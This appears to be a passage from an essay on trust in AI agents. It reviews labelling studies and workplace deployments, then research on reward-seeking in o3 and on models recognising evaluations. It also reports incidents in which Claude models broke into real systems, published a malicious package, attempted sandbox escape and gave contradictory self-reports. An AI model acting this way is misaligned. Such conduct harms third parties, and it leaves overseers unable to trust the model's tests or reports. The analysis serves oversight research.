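Competence may account for some of the drop in trust, since the students also rated the email as the agent's least successful job, at 3.70 out of 5 when the others got at least 4.30. The design also makes it hard to tell whether it mattered more that the email could not be unsent, that it went to another person, or that it reflected on the student who sent it. High stakes alone did not produce the same reaction. When the agent checked which version of an assignment a student should submit, a mistake could have lost the student marks, but trust remained at 3.80. The agent only gave an answer, and the student could look at the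 file before acting on it.

These students had little experience with agents, so they might become less cautious as they use them. For now, the results suggest that the manager's colleagues could be content for the agent to compare hotels but object strongly if it wrote to a hotel in their name. A single question about how much they trust the agent would not reveal this difference.

### Calling an AI a teammate

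People may come to see an AI system as a teammate after working with it, or their employer may tell them it is one. One research group's survey and another's two experiments suggest that the two situations have different effects.

In the survey, 751 American employees who used AI at least once a week said how far they considered it a tool, a support or a teammate. Those who considered it a teammate tended to attribute more of a mind to it. The researchers divided mind into *agency*, which includes planning and setting goals, and *conscious experience*, which includes having feelings. Employees who attributed more agency to the AI found it more useful and had more cognitive trust in it, while those who attributed more conscious experience to it had more affective trust. The survey can't show whether attributing a mind to AI led to trust or the other way round.

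In one experiment, 505 students imagined an AI joining their team and read that it was either a "tool" or a "teammate". The word "teammate" led them to attribute more agency and experience to the AI. Students who attributed more agency also expected the AI to be more useful, so the label indirectly raised expected usefulness by a small amount, 0.10 points. But among students who attributed the same agency and experience to the AI, those who had read "teammate" expected it to be 0.27 points less useful and harder to work with, and were less inclined to use it.

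The researchers think the label may also make people worry about their jobs, though they did not test this. Dividing the effect in this way requires an assumption that is hard to check, because the researchers randomly assigned the label but not how much of a mind each student saw in the AI. Students who like science fiction, for example, might be quicker both to see a mind in a program and to expect it to be useful.

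The other experiment, with 485 students, compared "teammate" with "support" and found a weaker effect. On a scale from 1 to 7, the AI's average agency rating was 4.68 with the teammate label and 4.35 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. For a human newcomer, the label made no difference to how much of a mind people saw. Most people already assume that a new colleague can think and feel, so the label adds no information.

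### Putting an AI on the organisation chart

Some employers have gone further than calling AI a teammate. In 2024 the software company Lattice announced that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like human workers. Fortune (2026) reports that the company withdrew some of their "rights" after criticism. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources for *Putting AI on the Org Chart* and found that 23% worked for organisations that list AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts. One executive described an agent with a job description and performance targets.

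Wiles and colleagues then ran an experiment to see whether the label affects how carefully managers check an AI system's work. The analysis covers 813 managers, who had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and the others reviewed job descriptions. Managers in each field reviewed the same documents but read different accounts of who had drafted them. Some read that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool. Others read that the author was an employee who reported to them, either an AI named ALEX-3 or a human named Alex.

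Across all the managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The effects that made the study well known appeared only among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their org charts.

| Outcome | Result with the "AI tool" label, where charts list AI agents | Change with the "AI employee" label, where charts list AI agents | Change with the "AI employee" label at other organisations |
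|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | −0.07 | +0.02 |
| Managers requesting a further review | 50% | +22 points | −3 points |
| Share of responsibility managers gave themselves | 51% | −9 points | +0.5 points |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | +8 points | +2 points |

The accuracy score combines the share of real errors that a manager found with the share of her flags that were correct. Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and she flags 12 passages, 8 of them correctly. She has found 40% of the errors and 67% of her flags are correct, which gives a score of 0.5. The drop from 0.44 to 0.37 is about 16%, and requests for further review rose by 44%.

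*Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) presented the experiment to readers of the *Harvard Business Review*. The Boston Consulting Group, where several of the researchers work, summarises the article as showing that managers found 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee, but does not mention that the effect was confined to a minority of managers. An employer with no AI on its organisation chart could wrongly conclude that calling AI an employee would make its managers careless.

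Even the result for the minority calls for caution. If the proportion was the same as in the survey, the minority included about 190 managers, or some 60 for each label. The researchers did not randomly assign which organisations had AI agents on their charts, and those that did tend to be larger and keener on AI. Wiles and colleagues checked company size, industry and managers' use of AI, and found that none of them explained the pattern. They had also expected the label to matter mainly where people were used to the idea of an AI employee, which makes the result more credible than one they had not expected.

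The descriptions also differed in how long managers had worked with the AI. Managers in the tool group read that they had only recently started using it, while those in the ALEX-3 group read that it had been on their team for six months. Someone might reasonably check an assistant's work less after six months, whatever its title. But Alex, the human employee, had also been there for six months, and managers checked his work no less carefully than the tool's.

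That comparison also raises a problem for Wiles's own explanation of the result. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, she said that managers stop thinking they are working with a tool and start thinking they are delegating to an employee. If delegation fully explained the result, managers should have relaxed with Alex too. The paper offers a fuller account, in which an AI employee falls between the familiar categories. Managers regard it as responsible for its own work, as they would a person, but don't supervise it like one. Another manager told the researchers that when an AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". But the technology can't be penalized, for example by losing a bonus, so the people around it still have to deal with the consequences.

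Asking for a second review might make up for a careless first one. In the experiment, managers earned a reward for requesting further review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and paid a penalty if they had caught most of them. Those who had reviewed badly were therefore often right to ask. Suppose, for illustration, that managers catch 44% of errors under the tool label and 37% under the employee label, that they pass on 50% and 72% of documents, and that a second reviewer catches a proportion *r* of the errors still there. The share of errors that gets past both people is

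Tool label: 0.56 × (1 − 0.50*r*)

Employee label: 0.63 × (1 − 0.72*r*)

The two are equal when *r* is about 40%. If the second reviewer catches half of the remaining errors, slightly fewer get through under the employee label, 40% compared with 42%. If she catches only a fifth, more get through, 54% compared with 50%. Even in the better case, someone else has to do a lot of extra work. The second reviewer may also check less carefully if she thinks of the author as an AI employee.

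The label doesn't seem to bring a benefit that justifies this risk. Employers often hope it will make staff more willing to use AI, but Kropp, Bedard and colleagues report that it did not meaningfully increase managers' intention to adopt the technology. There was little room for an increase, because about 90% of managers in the tool group who had no AI agents on their charts already wanted to adopt it.

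*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that simply pairing an employee with an AI can make that employee seem like the main person responsible when a lending or hiring decision goes wrong. This looks like the opposite of what Wiles and colleagues found, but the findings may be compatible, since Wiles and colleagues asked managers to divide up responsibility for documents they had reviewed themselves. A manager could feel less responsible for her AI employee's mistakes while other people hold her more responsible for them. She would then check its work less, despite having more reason to check it.

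Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation. That advice conflicts with the experiment less than it seems to, because an employer can follow it without giving the agent a name or a place on the organisation chart. Wiles and colleagues likewise suggest that organisations that put agents on the chart should make a particular person responsible for each agent's work, and set standards for reviews so that people can't pass doubtful documents along.

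### Effects on the human teammates

A new member of a team also changes how the others work with one another. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Lakhani and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment on how AI affects a team's performance, its use of members' expertise and its social life. An AI system could improve all of these without anyone trusting it more, so these outcomes are not measures of trust. They matter here because a system that people are happy to rely on could still weaken team members' trust in one another.

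Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, found signs of this in 33 small groups of students. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes the experiment in detail. Each group had about 18 minutes in an online chat to decide whether to send rescuers up a mountain to a stranded climber as a storm approached. Partway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen groups had three students each, and the other 16 had two students and an AI that the researchers had instructed to behave like a peer.

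The AI was the most talkative member of every group it joined, although its messages contained less new information than the students' messages. The students still took up its points about as much as each other's.

The students in these groups responded less to what other members wrote, averaging 0.065 on a measure of this responsiveness, compared with 0.098 in the all-student groups. They also felt that members had a less equal say. Their sense of belonging was lower too, at 4.58 compared with 5.27, but that difference was only borderline statistically significant. These gaps did not widen during the conversation, so the AI seems to have affected the groups from the start rather than gradually.

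Group size complicates the comparison, because the AI groups had two students and the other groups had three. With fewer students in the group, each would be expected to write more, but students in the AI groups wrote less, which suggests that the AI was taking up room in the conversation. We can't tell from the experiment whether it mattered that the teammate was an AI. A talkative student who added little might have had the same effect, and the researchers did not include groups with such a student.

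Within the AI groups, students felt less valued where the AI wrote more of the conversation, with a correlation of −0.52. With only 16 groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.8 to just below zero, so the true relationship could be very strong or very weak. If the relationship is real, having the agent write less could be an easy improvement.

### Earning trust at work

Students in an 18-minute chat have little time to learn what an AI teammate is good at. Employees who used the Team Agent, the proactive workplace assistant, had up to five months, but four of the 17 people Qadri and colleagues interviewed had used it for only a week. The research team included the agent's developers and researchers from the same company, though the interviewers had not helped build it and told participants so.

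One user objected to how much the agent did without being asked. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," this person said, but added that they might accept more independence if the agent earned it. Another user compared the agent to a junior employee, who gets easy tasks first and more freedom after doing them well. Some teams took this approach. One treated the agent as a new hire and kept it to small jobs in the team's own chat, where people could correct its mistakes before anyone outside the team saw them.

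This approach works with people partly because their abilities tend to go together. A new engineer who can trace a difficult fault will usually know better than to tag a vice president in routine reports. The Team Agent's abilities did not go together. One user said it did some things very well and others very badly, a combination that is rare in a person. It once found a bug in a way that another user thought no human would have tried, but it also filled documents with mistaken comments. In one team, developers arrived in the morning to find many comments from it pointing out "errors" that were just differences between an old draft and a new one. A team could therefore predict little from the agent's success at one kind of job about how it would do at another, and would have to give it more freedom in each only as it succeeded there.

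The users also found it hard to tell whether the agent had learned anything. One asked it to respond less, and it agreed, but she could not see what had changed in its memory. When a new employee agrees to write fewer messages, colleagues can be fairly sure he has understood and will remember.

Trust depended on how the agent was introduced as well as on what it did. Members of teams that had chosen to try it tended to be patient with its mistakes, and one compared it to a puppy that you don't trust yet but that has potential. The user who said the agent had asserted its space also felt that the company had "thrust" it upon the team. But people who came to dislike the agent may remember its introduction less kindly, and interviews held afterwards can't separate that from the effect of the introduction itself.

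People reacted differently to the AI's friendliness. One user trusted it more because it seemed to understand the team as human beings. Others disliked its praise, which they attributed to language models' tendency to flatter. The first user's trust fits the correlation between personlikeness and perceived benevolence, but the other reactions suggest that the same manner can put some people off.

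People showed their distrust most clearly through their behavior. One user soon began ignoring the agent, and another felt obliged to watch everything it did. Several groups moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats that the agent could not read. People also changed how they treated one another. When somebody asked for help in a group chat and the agent reacted, colleagues sometimes assumed it was handling the request and said nothing, although it was not helping. These accounts come from one company's employees and concern one agent, but the employees had real work at stake, unlike the participants in the imaginary teams.

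### Whether people trust the right systems

Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether the trust was justified. Researchers would also need to know how trustworthy the system was, and most of these studies had no working AI system to assess. The AI analyst who joined the book tour did not exist. The assistant on the Reddit page displayed text that the researchers had prepared in advance, so participants' ratings of its concern for their interests could not be right or wrong.

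The experiment on AI employees comes closest to testing whether people's trust was justified, because the researchers knew where the errors were. The documents were equally faulty under every label, so better work could not explain any drop in care. In the advertising experiment, people may have been right to edit the AI's text less, because teams that included an AI produced better text than all-human teams. But those teams produced worse images, so leaving the images alone would have been less sensible.

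Both cases concern competence. To learn whether people can recognise good aims, researchers could build the manager's two imaginary booking agents, one that seeks hotels that suit the team and one that seeks commission. They could give both the same friendly manner and have each plan several real trips to cities where the two aims lead to the same hotel. They would then ask people how much they trusted each agent and let them decide how much of the next trip to check before the agent paid for it.

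People would probably trust the two agents equally at first, having seen the same behaviour from both. The researchers could then let one group of participants question the agents, give a second group a statement from the developer, and have a third try each agent in a city where the best hotel pays no commission. If a group began to check the commission-seeking agent more and the other one less, then the questioning, statement or trial would have given them real evidence about the agents' aims. If they only came to trust both agents more, it would have reassured them without helping them choose.

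## Whether an AI system's motives can be known well enough to ground trust

Experimenters who trained a booking agent to seek commissions would know what it pursued, but a manager who buys an agent has to infer its aims. She can watch what it does in varied situations, ask it about itself, find out how its developer trained it, or rely on someone who has examined the network's internals. Such evidence is useful only if an agent with bad aims would be less likely to produce it than an agent with good ones.

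### How much a passed test can show

Suppose the manager starts out 90% confident that her agent's aims are good, which is odds of 9 to 1. She sets it a series of test trips on which a commission-seeking agent would be tempted to choose a worse hotel. A well-motivated agent passes each test 99% of the time, and a badly motivated one passes 60% of the time. Every pass multiplies her odds by 0.99/0.60, or 1.65. After ten independent passes they are

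9 × (0.99/0.60)^10 ≈ 1,346 to 1

so she can be about 99.9% confident.

Now suppose that a badly motivated agent often recognises the tests and passes 95% of them. The same ten passes give odds of only

9 × (0.99/0.95)^10 ≈ 13.6 to 1

or about 93%. A failure would still tell her a lot. If the agent failed the very first test, her confidence would drop from 90% to 64%, or to 18% if badly motivated agents passed only 60% of the time.

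More tests would help her only if the results were independent. The 95% might be an average. Perhaps a badly motivated agent has a 90% chance of recognising every test of this kind and doing as well as a good one, and a 10% chance of recognising none and passing 60% of them. Its chance of passing any single test would still be about 95%, but after the first few passes, further ones would add almost no evidence about its motives.

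| How a badly motivated agent does | Confidence after 10 passes | Confidence after 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Passes 60% of tests, independently | 99.9% | Above 99.99% |
| Passes 95% of tests, independently | 93% | 99.8% |
| Probably recognises all the tests, otherwise passes 60% | 91% | 91% |

In 96% of cases, a recent model considered that it might be under evaluation, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's account of its testing. This doesn't mean that the model's aims are bad, since an honest shopkeeper may also notice an inspector and carry on as usual. But it makes the manager's position more like those in the lower rows of the table than the one in the first.

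### Whose approval a model seeks

Developers train current models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, an automated process called a *grader* scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to pursue what its developers wanted, or it may learn to pursue whatever it expects the grader to reward, which is called *reward-seeking*. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it is pursuing.

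*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a model follows its grader, which works by changing what the model believes about the grader. A belief in this sense is information that the model recalls and acts on. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. The two styles are equally correct, so if each copy wrote in the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was following the grader.

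The documents had to describe a grader whose taste differed from someone else's, because a model that had read only about the grader's taste might have assumed that users shared it and used double quotation marks to please them.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a different known party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which had learned its role least well and slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

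They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against the users, the company's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to documents of every kind.

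The same thing happened with honesty, which matters more than quotation marks. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, the late version broke its promise 87% of the time. When the two preferences were swapped, it did so 9% of the time. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator, had similar results.

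When the grader rewarded honesty, the late version broke its promise less often than the early one, so a tester who had seen only that condition would have preferred the late version. But its better behaviour depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward.

These results come from one training run and short tasks. On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the increase was smaller and the evidence mixed. The extra training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same approach on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Such training may not always produce reward-seeking, or the procedure may have needed adjusting, since Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before they got reliable results.

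A reward-seeking booking agent would choose well for the manager wherever it expected a grader to reward what she wants, and it would not be hostile to her. But once she has bought it, there may be no grader, and no grader ever scored it on how she weighs a colleague's sleep against the price of a flight. Good results in training would give her little idea of what it would do without a grader.

### Four security incidents

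Anthropic's Claude models have done damage while trying to finish their assigned tasks. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which models broke into outside organisations' systems during security exercises. Each model had to find secret information belonging to a fictional target. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

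In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a company's live database. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because its name was nearly the same as the fictional company's. A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, broke into a stranger's system and stopped after recognising a real company's name. In the remaining case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an exercise it could no longer complete, but the command to do so didn't work.

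Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents. It still describes the behaviour as misaligned because the models interpreted the evidence in ways that suited the task and were reckless about harm.

To judge whether the models failed to work out where they were because they were incompetent, we can ask, as with the medical assistant that gives unsafe advice, whether a more capable system would have done better. For Mythos 5, the evidence suggests that ability was not the main problem. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident separately, the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

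This comparison may exaggerate the bias, because nobody had told the fresh copies that they had no internet access. A reasonable person who had been told so would also need more persuading to believe otherwise. But a reasonable person would have checked before doing anything that could hurt a stranger, and Mythos 5 never tested its surroundings systematically.

The results of another experiment are harder to explain as a mistake about the facts. Researchers restarted the model just before it committed to publishing the package and added signs that the system was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, much as before. When a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked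 for a simulated way to publish it.

So Mythos 5 could recognise that the danger might be real and still carry on. That is a failure of aims, in that the model was disposed to pursue the task with too little regard for other people, though not necessarily to harm anyone. The disposition was also inconsistent. A reminder to leave other systems alone stopped the model 90% of the time when it came last in the model's context, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

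The case of Opus 4.7 is more mixed. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, because the model already accepted that it was. But when researchers added a notice forbidding access, the share of runs in which the model touched the company's site fell from about 69% to 23%, and in most of those remaining runs it only read pages. A firmer note from the user reduced the share to zero. The model therefore took permission into account, but it raised whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. A new employee who so rarely raised the question might need training more than a change of character.

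Newer models did better when Anthropic recreated the exercises in simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. In other coding tasks that no model could finish inside its *sandbox* (the sealed-off environment meant to contain it), Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Part of this improvement could come from better judgement, because the newer model was less likely to conclude that it was in a simulation. But it was also less likely to cause severe harm when it did reach that conclusion, which is better evidence that its aims had changed. The evidence is still limited, because whenever Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action, it had correctly described its surroundings as simulated. These runs don't show what it would have done if it had mistaken a real setting for a simulated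 one.

### What a system says about itself

The manager can easily ask the agent about its aims, but a denial would be much less informative than an admission. Suppose 30% of commission-seeking agents would admit it when asked, and no well-motivated agent would. A denial would then raise her confidence that the agent is well-motivated from 90% to only about 93%.

Anthropic's investigators questioned copies of the models at many points in the incidents, and the answers varied with the question. Opus 4.7 answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised to access the real company's system. When the investigators then asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model acknowledged every time that the permission did not. This answer was more accurate, but the model had not raised the question itself while it was working.

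When asked to suppose it knew for certain that its target was real, the research model said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not go ahead. In 210 of those 225, it then carried on, usually after arguing that its present targets were simulated. Its answer may still have accurately described what it would do if it were certain. The manager could face the same problem if her agent said it would never favour a hotel for its commission, then found some other reason to book a hotel that paid commission.

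Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers under ordinary questioning, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time. Anthropic points out that when two of the model's answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report of what it believed.

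The reasoning that a model writes while it works has an advantage over its answers to later questions, because it isn't prompted by a questioner's suspicion. Opus 4.7 wrote plainly that it had reached a real website, and without that text the investigators might have thought it had made the same mistake as Mythos 5. But written reasoning can be incomplete. In tests designed to detect reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 wrote about their grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in some transcripts, a model aimed its actions at the grader without mentioning it.

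### What training history can explain

A developer knows what it rewarded, which the manager can't find out by watching the agent. If she learned that the developer had scored trips by the commission they earned, she would have good reason to lower her starting confidence of 90% before running any tests. But the model may have learned something other than what the developer rewarded. In one experiment, a game-playing system was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead.

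Anthropic had full access to its own training records and still could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It did find milder examples in about 0.025% of training episodes, where the model took a reckless, dishonest or destructive action and justified it by saying the website or application was simulated. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card. The setting was simulated, as the model said, but the model may have learned to assume this whenever it was unsure. The behaviour became less common during training, which counts against the idea that training steadily rewarded it.

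Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible. The model earned a reward on these tasks only by accepting failure. Anthropic instead released a version trained without them, which employees found more usable and whose safety results looked similar. It now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider range of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

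More varied training exposes habits that work only in special cases, which might help teach good aims, but it may also encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which includes contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for what makes a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, including seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a deliberately simple mathematical model.

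If a model trains on 100 kinds of task in equal amounts, for example, a trick that suits one of them helps 1% of the time, while working out what the grader rewards helps every time. Wanting to do what the developers intended would also help every time if the graders were accurate. Variety alone therefore doesn't favour good aims over reward-seeking, and where a grader is flawed, a reward-seeking model scores higher.

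This makes Anthropic's experiment with impossible tasks harder to interpret. The model may have learned to respect obstacles, or it may have learned that graders now reward giving up. If the latter, its improved score would be weaker evidence of what it will do when it doesn't expect a grader. Researchers could use Højmark and colleagues' method to help distinguish the two, by giving copies of the model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and checking whether both still stop at the obstacle.

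### Evidence from inside the network

When a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers look for patterns in activations that correspond to ideas, including ideas that never appear in the model's writing. Anthropic used two tools for this to study the incidents. One describes activations in a paragraph of text, and the other measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a particular word.

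Mythos 5 explicitly described its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the first tool's output described something as real, with no such doubt in the nearby text. The second tool found patterns linked to words like "perhaps" at 11.6% of text positions where the model was calling its surroundings simulated, compared with 8.2% elsewhere.

This is some evidence that the model's confident statements left something out, but Anthropic considers it weak. The tool that generates the descriptions can make things up. It sometimes described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing out an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the tool may only have been summarising that text.

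Even an accurate reading would show what information the model had, not what it was pursuing. The manager's agent could represent each hotel's commission in its activations because it had read the figure on a web page, and still choose hotels on their merits. To connect the information with a motive, researchers have to change the model's representation of it and see whether the behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues describe such an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its behaviour shifted and it earned less reward in training. So the representation affected what the model did, at least in the training tasks.

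Inspection could be particularly valuable if its errors were unrelated to whether a model recognises tests. Suppose an inspection clears 90% of well-motivated systems and 30% of badly motivated ones. If a manager's tests have left her 91% confident that a system is well motivated, a clear result would triple her odds from 10 to 1 to 30 to 1, or about 97%. In the delegation example, a competent agent with wide powers was worth using only if it was more than about 95% likely to be aligned, so the result would change her decision. If the inspection cleared 80% of badly motivated systems, a clear result would raise her confidence only to about 92%.

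To learn which figure is closer to the truth, researchers have to test their tools on models whose aims they already know. Højmark and colleagues trained three such models to please a particular party, but they warn that this relatively brief training probably instilled surface habits more than deep preferences. Tools that reliably find such habits could still miss an aim that a model acquired gradually over a long training run.
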